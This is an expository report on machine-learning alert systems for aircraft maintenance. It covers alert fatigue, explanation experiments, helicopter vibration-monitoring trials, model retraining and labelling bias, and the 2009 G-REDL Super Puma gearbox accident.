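Research on cyber security describes in more detail what people do when most alerts are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on the analysts who check computer networks for attacks. At one large site, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, compared with the 3.5% of alerts that were true at the invented airline's original threshold. Analysts cope by skimming for high severity ratings, relying too much on those ratings, or writing rules that suppress whole groups of alerts.

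A maintenance reviewer who is tired of one unreliable sensor could easily do the same, for example by setting the software to close that sensor's alerts automatically. That rule creates a second threshold that the supplier, the manager and perhaps the next reviewer know nothing about. The airline should require the same signed document for such a rule as for a threshold change.

The survey is weaker evidence on whether fatigue worsens analysts' judgement. Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' own impressions, and only a small part of the research they cover comes from working security centres. Security work also differs from engine monitoring because analysts face opponents who try to hide among the false alerts.

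Still, a modest loss of attention would cancel the benefit of the lower threshold. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 4 of the 18 alerts on failing engines, the airline ends up with six undetected faults, the same as with the stricter threshold and perfect reviewers. With the lower threshold, however, each of the four dismissals has a reviewer's name on it, while the four extra faults missed under the stricter threshold have no recorded review decision. A manager who sets a low threshold and hires too few reviewers therefore shifts the apparent blame onto the reviewers.

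### Experiments on explanations and automation bias

Reviewers can also trust a system too much, which is known as automation bias. If they accept a false alert, the airline usually pays for an unnecessary inspection. A low score on a failing engine is more dangerous, because staff who trust the model may explain away a pilot's report of unusual vibration.

An explanation might help a reviewer see when the model is wrong, or it might only make the model more convincing. The largest recent test of Shapley explanations, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the second possibility. It recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from card fraud, credit, income and maternal health data, not maintenance.

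Each participant saw a model's risk score and decided whether the case was a risk. Some cases came with no explanation, while others included a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short written reasons, calculated with one of eight versions of the method. The layout stayed the same, and participants did not know which version they saw.

None of the eight versions produced a statistically significant change in accuracy compared with no explanation. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without one. Three versions, including the conditional version of SHAP, clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. Participants became faster as they reviewed more cases, but no more accurate.

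The result does not rule out a useful gain in accuracy. For the conditional version, the odds ratio for a correct decision with an explanation, compared with none, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they would be right between about 73% and 85% of the time with one. The claim that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is a little strong, since one version had almost no effect.

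Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence without higher accuracy as a risk of automation bias. This is reasonable, but direct evidence would have to show that people followed the model's wrong scores more often when they had an explanation. Participants made many more mistakes when the model's error was large, but they may have followed the model, or those cases may have been hard for everyone.

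Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether the usual technical measures of an explanation predict how people respond to it. Measures such as faithfulness to the model did not predict greater clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer inputs. An assessor's computer tests of a SHAP module may therefore reveal faults, but they cannot replace a test with reviewers.

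Explanations have helped in other settings. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues asked workers at an electronics factory to judge whether products had defects. Some saw only an AI system's assessment, while others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced it. Over 9,600 assessments, the workers with heat maps performed 7.7 percentage points better. Radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays performed 4.7 points better with heat maps, over 5,650 assessments.

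The type of evidence probably explains part of the difference. When a heat map marks a place on a circuit board, a worker can look there for a defect. A SHAP chart directs a reviewer to a temperature reading, and studying the reading more closely doesn't show whether the engine is damaged. If this is right, an explanation for an aircraft alert will help most when it leads to something a mechanic can inspect, such as a particular bearing.

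The two studies also made different comparisons. Senoner and colleagues tested whether AI assistance worked better with a heat map than without one, using images that contained all the necessary evidence. A maintenance reviewer, by contrast, often has to decide whether to obtain more evidence.

There is less evidence from maintenance staff. The ratings by three machining engineers in Chen and colleagues' study do not show whether explanations improve decisions. Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* that AI carries more risk in areas that affect flight safety than in an airline's business functions. The experiments on fraud and factory inspection can't show how often an airline's reviewers would wrongly dismiss an alert.

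### Human oversight as a safeguard

Ben Green doubts that adding a human reviewer makes a flawed system safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. His main objections are that people often cannot do the checking the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to justify using poor algorithms because officials can point to the human in charge.

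He wrote about government decisions, such as those on benefits or criminal justice, but his second objection applies well to maintenance. An airline could defend a weak model by saying that an engineer reviews every alert. The engineer would then take the blame for mistakes caused by the model, the threshold or an unmanageable workload.

One argument for human review is that aircraft are easier to check than people. A judge cannot inspect a defendant to see whether they will commit another crime, but a reviewer can send a mechanic to look inside an engine. This is a good argument when the model flags an engine and the reviewer asks for an inspection, but it doesn't apply to faults that the model scored too low to trigger an alert.

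Another reply is that the airline needs reviewers anyway. Without them, the invented airline would have to inspect engines after about 500 false alerts a year or raise the threshold and miss more faults. This is a sound reason to employ reviewers as a filter, but it doesn't show how well they work as a safeguard, which the airline can measure separately.

Green proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. An airline could gather that evidence by mixing old cases with known outcomes into its reviewers' normal work, much as airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of luggage. If reviewers dismissed 10 of 50 cases that had turned out to be real faults, the airline would estimate that they wrongly dismiss 20% of real faults. It would have to disguise the old cases well and make sure that none led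 to work on a real aircraft.

The airline could also use such a test to find out whether SHAP charts help, by showing them to only half of the reviewers. If those reviewers dismissed the same share of real faults as the others but were more confident, the airline would have good grounds for removing the charts from reviewers' screens and keeping them for investigators.

### The helicopter trial of 2006

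An early field test of machine-learned alerts took place on North Sea helicopters. The UK CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) traces the test to an incident in 2002, when a Super Puma's crew received a warning of metal chips in the main gearbox. Mechanics removed the gearbox and found a large crack in the bevel pinion, one of its gears. A crack of this type normally sheds no metal, but by luck a secondary crack had released a fragment. The helicopter's vibration monitoring had raised no alert, although some of its measurements had been changing.

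The CAA hired Smiths Aerospace, later part of GE Aviation, to develop a better system using data from Bristow Helicopters. According to FlightGlobal's *UK CAA awards R&D contract intended to bring significant improvements*, the CAA described it as an "artificial intelligence" system that would analyse data automatically.

The existing system set separate limits for individual vibration measurements. The new one learned which combinations of measurements were normal for each monitored component and scored how well each new set of measurements fitted. By default, it raised an alert when three of the last four scores fell below the threshold. Known faults were too rare to learn from, so the developers trained the system on ordinary fleet data, which also contained unnoticed faults. They estimated what percentage of the data was abnormal, and the software discarded the groups of measurements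 that seemed least typical. That estimate affected every later alert, so the record should include it alongside the threshold.

When the developers ran the system on recordings from the cracked pinion, one of its models showed a clear anomaly about 40 hours before the gearbox came off. This was encouraging, but the crack had prompted the research, so the result is weak evidence for how the system would handle new faults.

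Bristow began a six-month trial of the new system in May 2006. Between June and November, it raised 1,484 alerts from 35 component analyses, or about 42 per analysis. The existing system raised 1,381 from 32, or about 43 per analysis, so the new system did not reduce the workload. Its developers had deliberately set sensitive thresholds. Most of the alerts came from a few aircraft with persistent problems.

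The trial report describes 15 cases, chosen as examples:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| New system detected a fault that the existing one missed | 6, of which 5 were faults in the monitoring equipment |
| Both systems detected the fault | 4, of which 2 were in the monitoring equipment |
| Only the existing system detected the fault | 1 |
| Existing system raised a false or premature alert | 1 |
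| New system raised a false or premature alert | 2, one on the same gearbox as the row above |
| Outcome unknown | 2 |

The table shows that bad sensors and wiring caused much of what the new system found. A reviewer who assumed that every alert concerned a gearbox would often have sent mechanics to the wrong place. The developers picked the cases, so the table does not give a detection rate.

The one fault that only the existing system detected was damage to three bearings in a tail rotor. Other helicopters had suffered similar damage after a change of grease. According to the investigation, the training data may have contained readings from such damage, so the model may have learned to treat it as normal. The model may also have missed the fault because it combined eight measurements and was not sensitive enough to a change in one of them. An explanation of the model's scores would not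 have drawn anyone's attention to the damage, because the model had not raised an alert.

In most cases, nobody could confirm that there had been a fault. The trial counted an alert as correct if Bristow decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings returned to normal afterwards. A return to normal shows that the work changed the readings, but replacing a healthy gearbox can do that too. In one case, the new system had raised alerts for months before Bristow rejected a gearbox in March 2006 because of metal contamination. Bristow asked the manufacturer, Eurocopter, for a report on what it found when it took the gearbox apart, but received no reply. Without that report, nobody could establish whether the alerts were connected with the metal.

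The trial also showed how a routine reset can hide a fault. Staff normally gave the existing system a new reference level after investigating an alert. If the readings stayed abnormal, the system might treat them as normal and raise no further alerts. The new system kept raising alerts until the readings improved, but it also had a button that reset a trend after maintenance. An airline should record each use of such a button in the same way as a dismissed alert.

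After the first trial, the developers added an early form of explanation called Influence Factors, which estimated how much each vibration measurement contributed to an alert. They also converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so that one threshold could apply to every component. But a single threshold gives a missed fault on an oil cooler fan the same weight as one on the pinion. The earlier cost calculation implies that components with more expensive failures should have lower thresholds.

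In a second trial, from January to June 2008, GE's analysts reviewed the alerts first and sent Bristow a daily report on the anomalies to follow up. This reduced Bristow's work but gave GE part of the reviewer's role. If GE's analysts had left a real fault out of the report, Bristow would have had no reason to investigate it. An airline that uses such a service should require the supplier to record each alert it leaves out, who made that decision and why.

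The UK CAA concluded that the two trials had shown better fault detection and fewer false alerts. Since the alert rate in the first trial was about the same as the old system's, the claim about false alerts is presumably based largely on the second. That trial introduced new models, the common threshold, the explanations and GE's daily reports together, so it would be hard to attribute any improvement to the explanations.

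By the time the report came out, AgustaWestland had licensed GE's system for its AW139 helicopter, and Eurocopter was preparing to test its own version. The CAA extended the work in *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data*. Mouterde and Bendisch (2013) also applied anomaly detection to helicopter vibration data in *New methodologies to improve health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) performance*. *Fault detection in operating helicopter drivetrain components* (2018) combined several vibration measurements into a single anomaly score. By 2022, however, none of this work had led to maintenance credit.

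## Periodic review and the decision to retrain

Reviewers can handle every alert carefully and still not notice that the model is getting worse. Suppose a manufacturer changes the design of its vibration sensor, and the new sensors read slightly high. Over three months, the invented airline's reviewers dismiss twelve alerts with the reason "new sensor, reads high". Each dismissal is reasonable on its own, but someone who saw all twelve together would ask why the airline keeps fitting these sensors, and whether one of the twelve engines really is vibrating too much. The purpose of a periodic review is to find such patterns in months of alerts, dismissals and failures.

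### What a review of single alerts misses

A model becomes less accurate when conditions move away from those in its training data. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, distinguish a change in the data from a change in what the data mean. If an airline moves aircraft to hotter routes, the temperature readings rise, but a given reading may still imply the same risk. If the new routes are also sandy, engines may start to fail at temperatures that used to be harmless, and the model needs to learn this. If the sensors are faulty, however, retraining on their false readings would build the error into the model. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that software that monitors only the error rate may not distinguish bad data from real changes in conditions.

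After operating conditions change, an anomaly detector may classify normal behaviour under the new conditions as abnormal and keep raising false alarms. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending the detector's decisions until engineers have retrained it. An airline that did this would get no alerts in the meantime and would have to resume any inspections it had used maintenance credit to cancel.

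The most direct way to detect drift is to track the model's errors, but that requires knowing which engines were really failing. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) describes the same difficulty in models that predict computer failures, where true labels take a lot of time and money to obtain. Many organisations therefore monitor the input data instead, but this also produces false alarms.

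Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five drift detectors on census data by drawing a new batch every day for 30 days from data that had not changed. The population stability index, a common detector, sorts readings into ten bins and compares the histograms. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. With this detector, an airline with 50 engines and one summary reading per engine per day could expect a false alarm nearly every day.

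The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions without bins, raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 and detected the largest real shifts up to 90% of the time. Another detector raised almost as few false alarms but missed nearly every shift. The study's detailed tables show the same false alarm counts with and without a stricter significance level, although Singh claims that it reduced them greatly.

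Missed faults become apparent only when someone compares in-service failures and workshop findings with the scores from earlier flights. A periodic review can make this comparison for every engine, including those with no alerts.

The review can also use SHAP to check whether the alerts have started to depend on different sensors. Temperature contributed 0.35 of the invented engine's 0.60 above the baseline, or 58%. If its average share across all alerts fell from 58% to 30% in three months, the temperature probes might be failing, or the supplier might have changed the model. SHAP is probably more reliable here than for explaining a single alert, because reviewers compare its output with earlier output from the same method. The comparison is valid only if the supplier keeps the baseline and the grouping of sensors the same.

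### The CAA's guidance for helicopters

Helicopter operators have held reviews like this for years. The UK CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (CAP 753, 2018) is guidance for operators that monitor rotors, gearboxes and drive shafts. Most large British helicopters flying over the North Sea have had such monitoring since the early 1990s, and the CAA made it compulsory in 1999 for those with more than nine passenger seats. The guidance predates most machine learning in maintenance and does not mention retraining, so applying it to retraining here is an inference.

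A new system normally goes through a "controlled service introduction", a trial period in ordinary service. Before it starts, the parties agree a plan with criteria for success, such as the rate of false alarms and how well the system's indications match real failures. During the trial, the company responsible for the design meets the customer and the operators to present the faults the system detected and missed, and the operators describe their experience. The customer closes the trial with the regulator's agreement once the system has met its targets.

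Periodic meetings continue afterwards to check the processing, the detection limits and the alert rates. The design company has to agree to any threshold change and should issue updated thresholds with approved maintenance documents such as a service bulletin. The CAA also warns against reducing false alerts by raising thresholds so far that the system misses developing faults.

The CAA sets a minimum detection rate of about 70% for the failure modes that occur on monitored parts, based on a review from the mid-1990s. The CAA does not say how many failures an operator needs to show that a system meets this minimum. A system that detected 7 of 10 failures would meet it, but the system's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

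For false alerts, the CAA suggests a limit of one alert leading to maintenance per 50 flight hours. It also suggests that no more than 5% of alerts should become "alarms", which it defines as alerts that turn out to require maintenance. Read literally, the 5% limit would favour a system whose alerts were nearly all false, so the CAA presumably means false alarms, where the maintenance was unnecessary.

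The most useful part of CAP 753 for machine learning is its procedure for removed parts. If an operator removes a part because of a failure connected with an alert, it must tell the design company which part it removed and which workshop received it, and supply the monitoring data. The design company should find the cause, compare it with the assumptions behind the monitoring system and report back. In 2012, after a recommendation from the UK's accident investigators, the CAA added a process for getting these reports to operators. In the 2006 trial, Bristow never received such a report from Eurocopter.

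### An agenda for a quarterly review

An airline can review its alert system and decide when to retrain it through programmes it already has, without a new committee. IATA notes that regulations already require airlines to run a reliability programme that collects failure reports and leads to corrective action. The FAA expects health monitoring to feed into the airline's Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System, which checks whether the maintenance programme works.

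For the invented airline at its original threshold, a quarter's agenda might look like this:

| Measure | Normal quarter | Trigger for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | About 130 | Fewer than 95 or more than 165 |
| Missed faults | 0 or 1 | Any; three or more suspend the model |
| Dismissals with the same reason on the same type of part | 1 or 2 | Five |
| Flights with no score | Below 1% | Above 2% |
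| Temperature's average share of the SHAP total | 58% | A change of 15 percentage points |
| Workshop reports still missing after 90 days | None | Any |

The airline expects two missed faults a year, or 0.5 a quarter. If misses occur independently at that rate, three or more will occur by chance in only about one in 70 quarters. Two or more will occur in about one in 11, so suspending the model after two would cause more disruption on weaker evidence. The limits on the number of alerts also assume that alerts occur independently, but in the helicopter trial a few aircraft produced most of them. A real airline should therefore set wider limits based on its own history.

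The airline's CAMO should chair the meeting. The meeting also needs a reviewer who handles the alerts, an engineer from the workshop, someone from the supplier who can explain the model and, if the airline has maintenance credit, the holder of the design approval. The supplier should not chair, because it may have to explain its own mistakes.

CAP 753 does not specify who may suspend a monitoring system. The airline should give one named manager the power to do so immediately, without the supplier's consent. Restarting the model should require a second signature and evidence that the problem is gone.

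Suspending a model is easy when its alerts are only advice, but it can ground aircraft when the airline has taken maintenance credit for the model. In Rajamani's example, an inspection every 500 flight hours replaced one every 100. If the airline's aircraft are spread evenly through the 500-hour interval, returning to the old schedule would immediately make four out of five overdue. A manager would therefore have a strong reason to leave a doubtful model running. Before taking the credit, the airline needs to agree with the regulator on a plan for catching up on inspections.

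### The labelling problem

To retrain the model, the supplier needs examples labelled as failures or as healthy parts. Suppose the airline removes 40 fuel pumps in a year because of alerts. They are removed before they can fail, so the airline can't tell from flight records which alerts were right. A workshop could take the pumps apart and might find that 10 were worn and 30 were healthy. If the supplier never receives those findings, it has to guess the labels.

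The supplier might count every removal as a failure. The new model would then learn to treat readings from 30 healthy pumps as signs of failure. It would raise alerts on similar pumps, the airline would remove them, and the next round of training would include more healthy pumps labelled as failures. The supplier's own tests might not reveal the mistake. If it labels its test data in the same way, all 40 alerts count as correct, although only 10 were.

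The supplier might instead label the removed pumps as survivors, because none of them failed in service. This is more dangerous, since the model would learn to treat readings from worn pumps as harmless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem in health care. In one example, a score correctly shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, fewer patients need admission, and a new score fitted to the results underestimates the drug's danger.

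The same thing can happen to pumps. Suppose 60% of pumps with a certain pressure pattern would fail within a month if left alone. The model's score is its estimate of that risk. Mechanics repair a share of these pumps equal to *k* times the score, and every repair works. If the supplier refits the model to what happened next, the new score is

$$s_{\text{new}} = 0.60\,(1 - k\,s_{\text{old}})$$

| Model | Score if *k* = 1 | Score if *k* = 5/3 |
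|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First retraining | 0.24 | 0 |
| Second retraining | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Third retraining | 0.33 | 0 |
| Long run | 0.375 | Alternates between 0.60 and 0 |

When *k* is 5/3, mechanics repair every pump that scores 0.60. None fail, so the retrained model gives the pattern a score of zero. Mechanics then repair none of these pumps, and 60% of them fail. When *k* is 1, the score settles at 0.375. That is the correct failure rate under the airline's current repair policy, but a reviewer who wants to know what will happen if nobody repairs this pump needs the original score of 0.60.

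Liley and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Scores keep oscillating if the response to them is strong enough, and can settle if it is mild. They also show that a better method of fitting models can perform worse in practice. They assume that each new model uses only data from the latest period, so a supplier that keeps its older records should see a weaker effect.

*SurvCF(t)* (2026) points out that leaving out parts removed before they fail also biases the training data. Suppose a part is equally likely to last any time from 0 to 1,000 flight hours, and the airline replaces every part at 500 hours. Half of the parts fail before then, after 250 hours on average. A supplier that used only data from the failed parts would conclude that the part lasts 250 hours on average, when the true average is 500.

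*Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) warns that this bias leads to replacing machines too often. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts a replaced part as having lasted at least until its replacement. This works well for replacement at fixed intervals, because the date doesn't depend on the part's condition. But after an alert, the airline removes the parts that look worst, so the estimator would tend to overestimate how long they would have lasted.

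Older, complete records do not fully solve the problem. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves, for demand forecasting, that an estimate based on both complete and cut-short records can move away from the right answer even if it starts there. If the supplier gives equal weight to the original average life of 500 hours and the new average of 250, its estimate falls to 375 hours. If the airline then replaces parts at 375 hours, the next estimate is 344, and with further rounds the estimate settles at 333.

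The best remedy is to have a workshop disassemble removed parts and label each one "fault found", "no fault found" or "unclear". The supplier should not treat unclear cases as failures. The alert's number should travel with the part so that the workshop knows which alert led to the removal. Even a teardown can't show when a worn pump would have failed, because engineers see only the outcome of the maintenance a machine actually received, as *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) observes.

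Liley and colleagues discuss one remedy, a hold-out set, which is a group of cases in which nobody acts on the score. An airline could use one for cabin fans, but it should not keep engines with alerts in service to see whether they fail. Scheduled inspections that take place regardless of the score provide some of the same information safely.

### The limits of sampling

The airline also needs to know how many faults there are among parts that raised no alert, and could examine a random sample of them. If a share *p* of these parts has a fault, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding nothing:

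$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If 300 parts are all healthy, the airline can be 95% confident that the missed-fault rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 5,000, the airline would need about 15,000 parts, all healthy.

Despite the 1% figure, a clean sample of 300 is almost no evidence that the model works, because the invented airline has a developing fault on only 1 in 5,000 flights. If the airline switched the model off and examined an engine after each of 300 random flights, it would still find no faults 94% of the time.

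Finding no faults in a sample of 15,000 flights without alerts would show only that these flights have fewer faults than flights in general. At the original threshold, the airline expects about two missed faults in 99,500 flights without alerts, or roughly 1 in 50,000. Confirming this rate would take about 150,000 examinations, more than one for every flight the airline operates in a year.

To find missed faults, engineers should investigate every failure in service and record what the workshop finds in engines that come in for other reasons. They can also examine engines that scored just below the threshold, between 0.50 and 0.60, where missed faults are probably more common. They would learn little from these engines about a failing engine that scored 0.10, so the airline should not present the missed-fault rate in this range as the rate for the whole fleet.

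### Retraining as a design change

Retraining a model can change which engines are inspected across the fleet. The airline should therefore treat retraining like a change to a part's design, even if the supplier calls it a routine update. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) notes that deploying a new model generally carries a higher risk, and that the best time to retrain depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well the models will perform in future.

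The airline should first check whether the model is the problem. *Staying Alive* (2025) includes a test on a refinery column with a drifting flow sensor. Retraining reduced the model's mean squared error from 0.200 to 0.169. But the sensor would still need repair, and its readings after the repair would no longer match the ones the retrained model had learned.

Anyone at the quarterly review could propose retraining. The supplier would prepare the new model, and the airline manager who signs threshold changes would approve it. If the system has maintenance credit, the design approval holder should agree too, as CAP 753 expects for a threshold. The FAA requires a procedure for analysing the impact of changes to the monitored fleet that may affect the airline's authorisation. It does not say whether a retrained model is such a change, but a careful airline would assume it is.

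Before approval, someone other than the developers should test the new model on confirmed failures that the supplier has never used for training. The CAA normally expects a helicopter system to be proven on deliberately damaged parts, and similar tests could supplement a short list of real failures. If the old model detects 18 of 20 held-back failures and the new one detects 19, the difference is too small to show that the new model is better. But if the new model misses a failure that the old one detected, the supplier should explain why before anyone relies on the new model. The airline also needs to add new failures to the test set over time, because a supplier that tunes every version to the same 20 will eventually have a model that does well on those and perhaps no others.

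The two models should then run side by side for a few months, with reviewers acting on the old one's alerts and engineers looking at every engine on which the models disagree. The airline would expect only five real faults in three months, which is too few to measure the new model's detection rate, but the trial can show whether the new model doubles the workload. It can also show whether the alert threshold is still suitable, since a score of 0.60 may be much more or less common with the new model.

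Sadeghian and colleagues tested an automated version of such controls. Their system retrains only if it detects drift, has enough labelled data and finds that performance has fallen. Otherwise it alerts a person or keeps running. A new model must pass a two-stage trial before it fully replaces the old one. If it fails, the system returns to the old model. If bad data caused the failure, the system blocks further retraining until the data recover or a long time limit expires.

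They predicted that this approach would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but they report that it did. They compared it with six alternatives on 13 data streams. When the penalty for retraining once was no higher than the penalty for one wrong prediction, dropping the trial stage improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. At higher penalties, there were four streams where their system beat retraining on every drift signal, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing, but only within a certain range of penalties.

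These results are weak evidence against trials for aircraft models, because Sadeghian and colleagues weighted every wrong prediction equally, while a missed engine fault can be far more serious than a false alert. Their results do suggest that a trial has a drawback, because the airline keeps using the worse model until the trial ends.

The airline should keep a copy of every model version that appears in its alert records, and have the previous version ready for use if the new one performs badly. If the airline retrained because conditions had changed, the previous version may also be unsafe, so the airline should return to scheduled inspections instead. The airline should tell reviewers about a new version before it goes live, including which kinds of alert will become more or less common. Otherwise, reviewers may dismiss a new type of alert because it is unfamiliar.

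### Frozen and continuously learning models

A frozen model stays the same until someone retrains it. A continuously learning model adjusts itself after each new labelled case. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two in 3,933 runs on artificial data, network attacks and loan defaults. The table shows average accuracy after the data had changed:

| Type of model | Artificial data | Network attacks | Loan defaults |
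|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, never retrained | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |
| Frozen, retrained when a detector signals drift | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Frozen, retrained when errors pass a limit | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Frozen, retrained on a schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Continuously learning, no full retraining | 77.4% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

Continuous learning outperformed the best frozen model by about 12 percentage points on two data sets and by 1 on the third. Among frozen models, retraining on a schedule did better on average than waiting for a signal. Models retrained when errors passed a limit used between 66% and 77% of their permitted retrainings before the data had changed, because noise triggered retraining. When the same change repeatedly appeared and disappeared, these models did slightly better than those retrained on a schedule, but the difference was not statistically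 significant.

Dasari's results depend on the models receiving the right answer immediately after each prediction, whereas an airline may wait months for a teardown and never receive one for most engines. A model that learned continuously from unverified removals would absorb the labelling errors described above. Dasari also used only simple linear models. The study rejected data from pumps and a wind farm, the pump data because the task was too easy.

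Continuous learning would also make an investigation harder. The model that scored an engine on Monday might no longer exist on Tuesday, so the airline would have to store a copy after every change. Nobody could approve each version before use. For an alert that affects safety, a frozen model with scheduled reviews seems better, even if somewhat less accurate between retrainings.

The retraining schedule has to allow time for approval. In Dasari's experiments, a new retraining could not begin until the last one had finished. When each retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, every other one was skipped. An airline that planned to retrain quarterly but needed four months for tests and approval would have the same problem.

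Retraining too soon after a change can also fail. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of forecasts for computer capacity, generally found that retraining only after signs of drift saved time with little loss of accuracy. But on one machine monthly retraining worked much better, possibly because the first retraining after the drift signal had too little data from the new conditions. An airline can set the retraining date at its periodic review, and can hold that review earlier if there are signs of drift, instead of retraining automatically.

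### When the supplier changes the model

Many airlines will not be able to examine a supplier's model. Suppose the supplier retrains it without telling the airline, and the example engine's readings now produce a score of 0.55 instead of 0.70. The model raises no alert, and the engine later fails. The supplier's engineers may be responsible for the error, but the airline is still accountable to the regulator for relying on the model. The manager who accepted a contract that allowed unannounced changes would have to explain that decision.

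The airline can check a model's behaviour without access to its internal workings. It could keep a file of readings from a few hundred past flights, including confirmed failures, and run the file through the supplier's live system every day. If the same engine readings score 0.70 on Monday and 0.55 on Tuesday, something has changed, and the airline can stop relying on the model until the supplier explains the difference. The file has to include any fleet data that the model uses for comparison, or the scores may change because the fleet data has changed.

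This test shows that the model changed, but not whether it got better or worse. The contract should therefore require notice before each retraining, a description of the training data and how the supplier labelled removed parts, results on failures the airline held back for testing, and a period when both versions run side by side. It should also let the airline refuse a new version, return to the old one and give investigators access to both. A small airline may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large manufacturer, but it can still use the alerts as advice if it keeps its scheduled inspections.

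## Accidents in which warnings were missed or mishandled

Keeping ordinary inspections alongside advisory alerts is a good safeguard only if somebody acts correctly on what they find. In 2009, both indicated a problem in a North Sea helicopter's main gearbox a week before the gearbox broke up, killing everyone on board. In 2016, engineers in Aberdeen saw a sign of a failing bearing in another helicopter but still released it to fly. In 2023, an American railway's detectors recorded a wheel bearing heating up before a train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio.

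The monitoring systems in these three cases compared measurements, such as the temperature of a bearing, with limits that people had set. None of the systems was a modern machine-learning model, so the cases can't show how a reviewer responds to a learned score or a SHAP chart. They do illustrate what can go wrong between a warning and a decision, and how much investigators can establish afterwards. We can't use them to estimate how often staff mishandle warnings, because warnings that engineers handle well don't lead to long official reports.

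### The Super Puma G-REDL, 2009

Bond Offshore Helicopters used the Super Puma registered G-REDL to carry oil workers between Aberdeen and North Sea platforms. On 1 April 2009, the helicopter's main gearbox failed on the way back from the Miller platform. The main rotor came off about 20 seconds after the first cockpit warning, and all 14 passengers and both pilots died.

The *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one of eight gears in the epicyclic module, the upper part of the gearbox.

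The helicopter monitored that module with a vibration system and a magnetic chip detector. According to the AAIB's *Air Accident Report* (2011), the vibration system calculated 98 indicators for the module's gears and bearings, but only 18 had an alert threshold, and none of those was for a bearing. The chip detector recorded a warning when a particle at least 2.3 mm long bridged a gap in it for 15 seconds.

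| Date | Chip warnings from the module | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 667 | The ground software displayed no alert |
| 25 March, first flights | 76 | Engineers saw the alert after the helicopter had left again, and let it complete the trip |
| 25 March, second flights | 94 | An engineer found a metal particle on the detector |
| 26–31 March | 0 | Engineers kept inspecting the detectors and found nothing |
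| 1 April | 4, starting three minutes before the oil-pressure warning | The pilots had no indicator for this detector |

The 667 warnings probably came from a single particle that kept making and breaking contact. The helicopter's data card had not closed down properly, perhaps because it was full, so the software showed no alerts on its summary screens and printed no health report. As a result, nobody investigated the warnings at the time, although they were still available in the software's menus. Bond knew that cards sometimes failed to close properly but did not know the full consequences.

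This apparently serious failure probably made little difference to the outcome, because engineers saw new warnings the next day. Their response to those warnings mattered much more.

The particle they found measured 2.88 by 0.8 mm. Under the maintenance manual, Bond's engineers should have removed the epicyclic module and collected any debris from a ring of magnets inside it, but they did not. The engineer who found the particle did not think it unusual, because mechanics had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and such work had left particles in other gearboxes.

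Bond was still concerned enough to plan to replace the whole gearbox. Its engineers had also noticed an odd vibration trend on a different gear, and they telephoned the manufacturer, Eurocopter, for advice. The trend later turned out to be an error in the ground software. The two companies discussed the matter by phone and email instead of using the standard report form. Eurocopter's specialist believed that Bond had found particles in the lower part of the gearbox, and Eurocopter also believed that Bond had already done the task in the manual. The specialist recommended a different check and wrote that if it showed nothing abnormal, "there is no need to ground the aircraft".

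Bond's engineers then tried to identify the particle using a general guide with no pictures. They decided it was silver or cadmium plating, which the guide classed as unimportant, but it had come from the gear that later failed. Bond cancelled the gearbox replacement, and the helicopter flew for another 36 hours (one passage in the full report gives 31).

The AAIB listed three contributory factors: how people dealt with the particle, the lack of any further sign from the existing detection methods, and the ring of magnets, which made debris less likely to reach a detector. The last two concern the design of the helicopter and its monitoring, not Bond's engineers. The AAIB could not establish why the crack started because that part of the gear was still on the seabed.

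In 2014, a Scottish court examined the same events in a fatal accident inquiry, in which a judge decides what caused a death and whether reasonable precautions might have prevented it. The senior judge, Derek Pyle, explained in *Fatal Accident Inquiry* (2014) that his determination had no legal effect and that his role was not to search for fault, though he would state any he found.

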